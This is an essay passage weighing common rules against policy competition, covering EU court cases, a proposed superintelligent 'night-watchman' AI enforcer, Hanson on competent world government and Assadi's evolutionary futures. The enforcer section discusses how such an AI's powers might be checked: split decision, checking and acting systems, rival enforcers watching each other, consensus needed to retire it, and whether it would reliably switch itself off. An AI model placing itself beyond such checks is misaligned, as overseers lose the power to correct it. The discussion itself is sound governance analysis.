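Gene-edited crops are a clearer case of a common rule preventing an experiment. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2018 that these crops fell under the Union's strict law on genetically modified organisms. After leaving the Union, Britain passed a law in 2023 that made it easier to grow and sell them in England. It could not have done this as a member, and the remaining members can now watch the results.

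Common rules can also make it easier for governments to compete. In 1979 the same court ruled that Germany could not ban a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. Products that are legal in one member country can generally be sold in the others, so shoppers can compare products made under different national rules. In 1999 the court applied similar reasoning to companies. A Danish couple had registered their business in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, and the court held that Denmark could not refuse to register its Danish branch.

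People elsewhere in the Union could then avoid similar requirements by registering in Britain, and many Germans did. Germany, which had required €25,000 to start a limited company, introduced a version in 2008 that requires only €1. A common rule had forced a government to respond to a neighbour's policy. The change was an improvement if the old requirement mostly kept out small businesses, and a race to the bottom if it protected creditors.

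Nobody has measured whether the Union has increased or reduced experimentation overall. These cases suggest that the kind of rule matters more than the number of rules. Rules that set only a minimum or open markets leave governments many policies to try, while a single detailed standard leaves them no alternatives to compare. The Union rarely waits for national trials before it sets a standard, so it benefits little from the contest Callander and Harstad describe.

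The European Union has avoided becoming too strong partly because it has no army, has a budget of about 1% of its members' income, and relies on national officials to carry out its laws. When France and Germany broke its limits on budget deficits in 2003, the other finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. Its members haven't fought one another, but NATO and American troops may have done as much as the Union to keep the peace. The Union could not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

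### An AI enforcer

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent AI to keep the peace between countries. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. It would also stop large-scale bioterrorism. Countries would keep their own taxes, schools and police.

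An AI enforcer would prevent wars that treaties can't, and it could leave nearly 200 governments free to disagree about most things. But it would also block early claims to resources in space, AI-enforced dictatorship and underhanded tactics in negotiations, so it would have to judge which governments are dictatorships and which bargains are fair. Countries also couldn't try to build an equally powerful AI unless the enforcer judged it safe.

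Under the proposal, a panel would settle unclear cases, or the system would settle them by predicting what a panel would decide. Changing the system's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers, which could make mistakes hard to correct. If there were five major powers and each independently had an 80% chance of supporting a needed change, they would all agree only 33% of the time. A consensus rule also gives little protection against changes that suit all the rulers, who might agree, for example, that the system should treat their exiled opponents as a threat to peace.

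In the example of the ten states, six could stop a greedy centre by resisting together, but even all the countries together could not stop this enforcer, because it has to be stronger than all of them to do its job. Its limits would therefore have to come from its design. The proposal suggests dividing its work among three systems, with one deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within the enforcer's powers and a third acting. It also discusses having American and Chinese enforcers watch each other, and the risk that they would disagree about whether to stop an invasion of Taiwan.

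Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to settlements around other stars, each with its own enforcer. It points out that identical enforcers would share any fault. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere means a 1% chance that every settlement has a flawed enforcer. With 100 independent designs, that almost certainly won't happen, but there is a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed. Variety is safer if the other settlements can survive one failure, but more dangerous if a single failure could destroy them all.

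Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only a narrow set of rules. That condition is sensible, but nobody can meet it yet. A time limit would help if people later found the rules too broad, but only if the system would reliably switch itself off.

### Hanson's competent world government

Hanson has worried that a world government would decay, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he considers the danger that it might work too well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He expects futarchy, if it works, to make much larger governments practical. A world government whose goal was to survive as long as possible while pleasing its residents might then be very good at suppressing rivals. Its culture could still drift in harmful directions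 until humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

A competent government could correct many mistakes, but it would judge them all by the goal it already had. Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that past governments left room for competition partly because they couldn't replace it. He expects more capable governments to widen the differences between societies, as those with good goals improve faster and those with bad goals decline faster. If there are many societies, the successful ones can eventually replace or teach the others, but if a single world government had a bad goal, there would be no other society to replace or teach it.

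In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, he still calls for much more effort to find competent ways of governing, because he thinks the world no longer has enough cultural variety or selection for unplanned evolution to keep societies healthy. His argument is speculative, since nobody has run even a small country by futarchy. But it gives a reason to prefer an enforcer that upholds a few prohibitions to one that pursues a goal for society as a whole, because the first would let cultures drift in different directions.

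### Competition that removes choice

The best reply to all these warnings is that competition can also take away humanity's control over its future. Assadi's main example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Few of them would probably have chosen this, and nobody could have prevented it.

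The same could happen again without any fighting. Suppose one of ten equally rich countries adopts a way of working that makes people miserable but lets its economy grow by 2% a year instead of 1%. Even if no other country copies it, that country will have 23% of the ten countries' total output after 100 years and 94% after 500. Assadi gives more extreme examples from the future. If digital minds did most of the world's work and could copy and alter themselves, competition might favour those that cared about nothing but work. Institutions that people value, including the markets and democracy that Goldstein and Salib defend, would survive only if they also helped the societies that kept them to compete.

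Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

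*P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)*

Someone who put these at 60%, 60% and 70% would have to accept at least a 25% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. To get that minimum below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard a nearly 80% chance of working when the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't offer his own estimates, and the formula can't show whether an evolutionary future would be bad. He warns that creating a world government to prevent one would increase the risk of global tyranny, and thinks that coordination between separate powers may be more promising.

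An AI enforcer that only kept the peace would still let countries compete in most other ways. But it would give every country something like the defensive advantage that once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands. A country could choose shorter working hours or slower growth without fearing conquest, even if its neighbours became far richer. It could still lose workers and companies to them, and faster-growing rivals could claim most of the unowned resources in space. Preventing these losses would require rules about migration, business and settlement, and each new rule would bring the enforcer closer to being a single AI controller.
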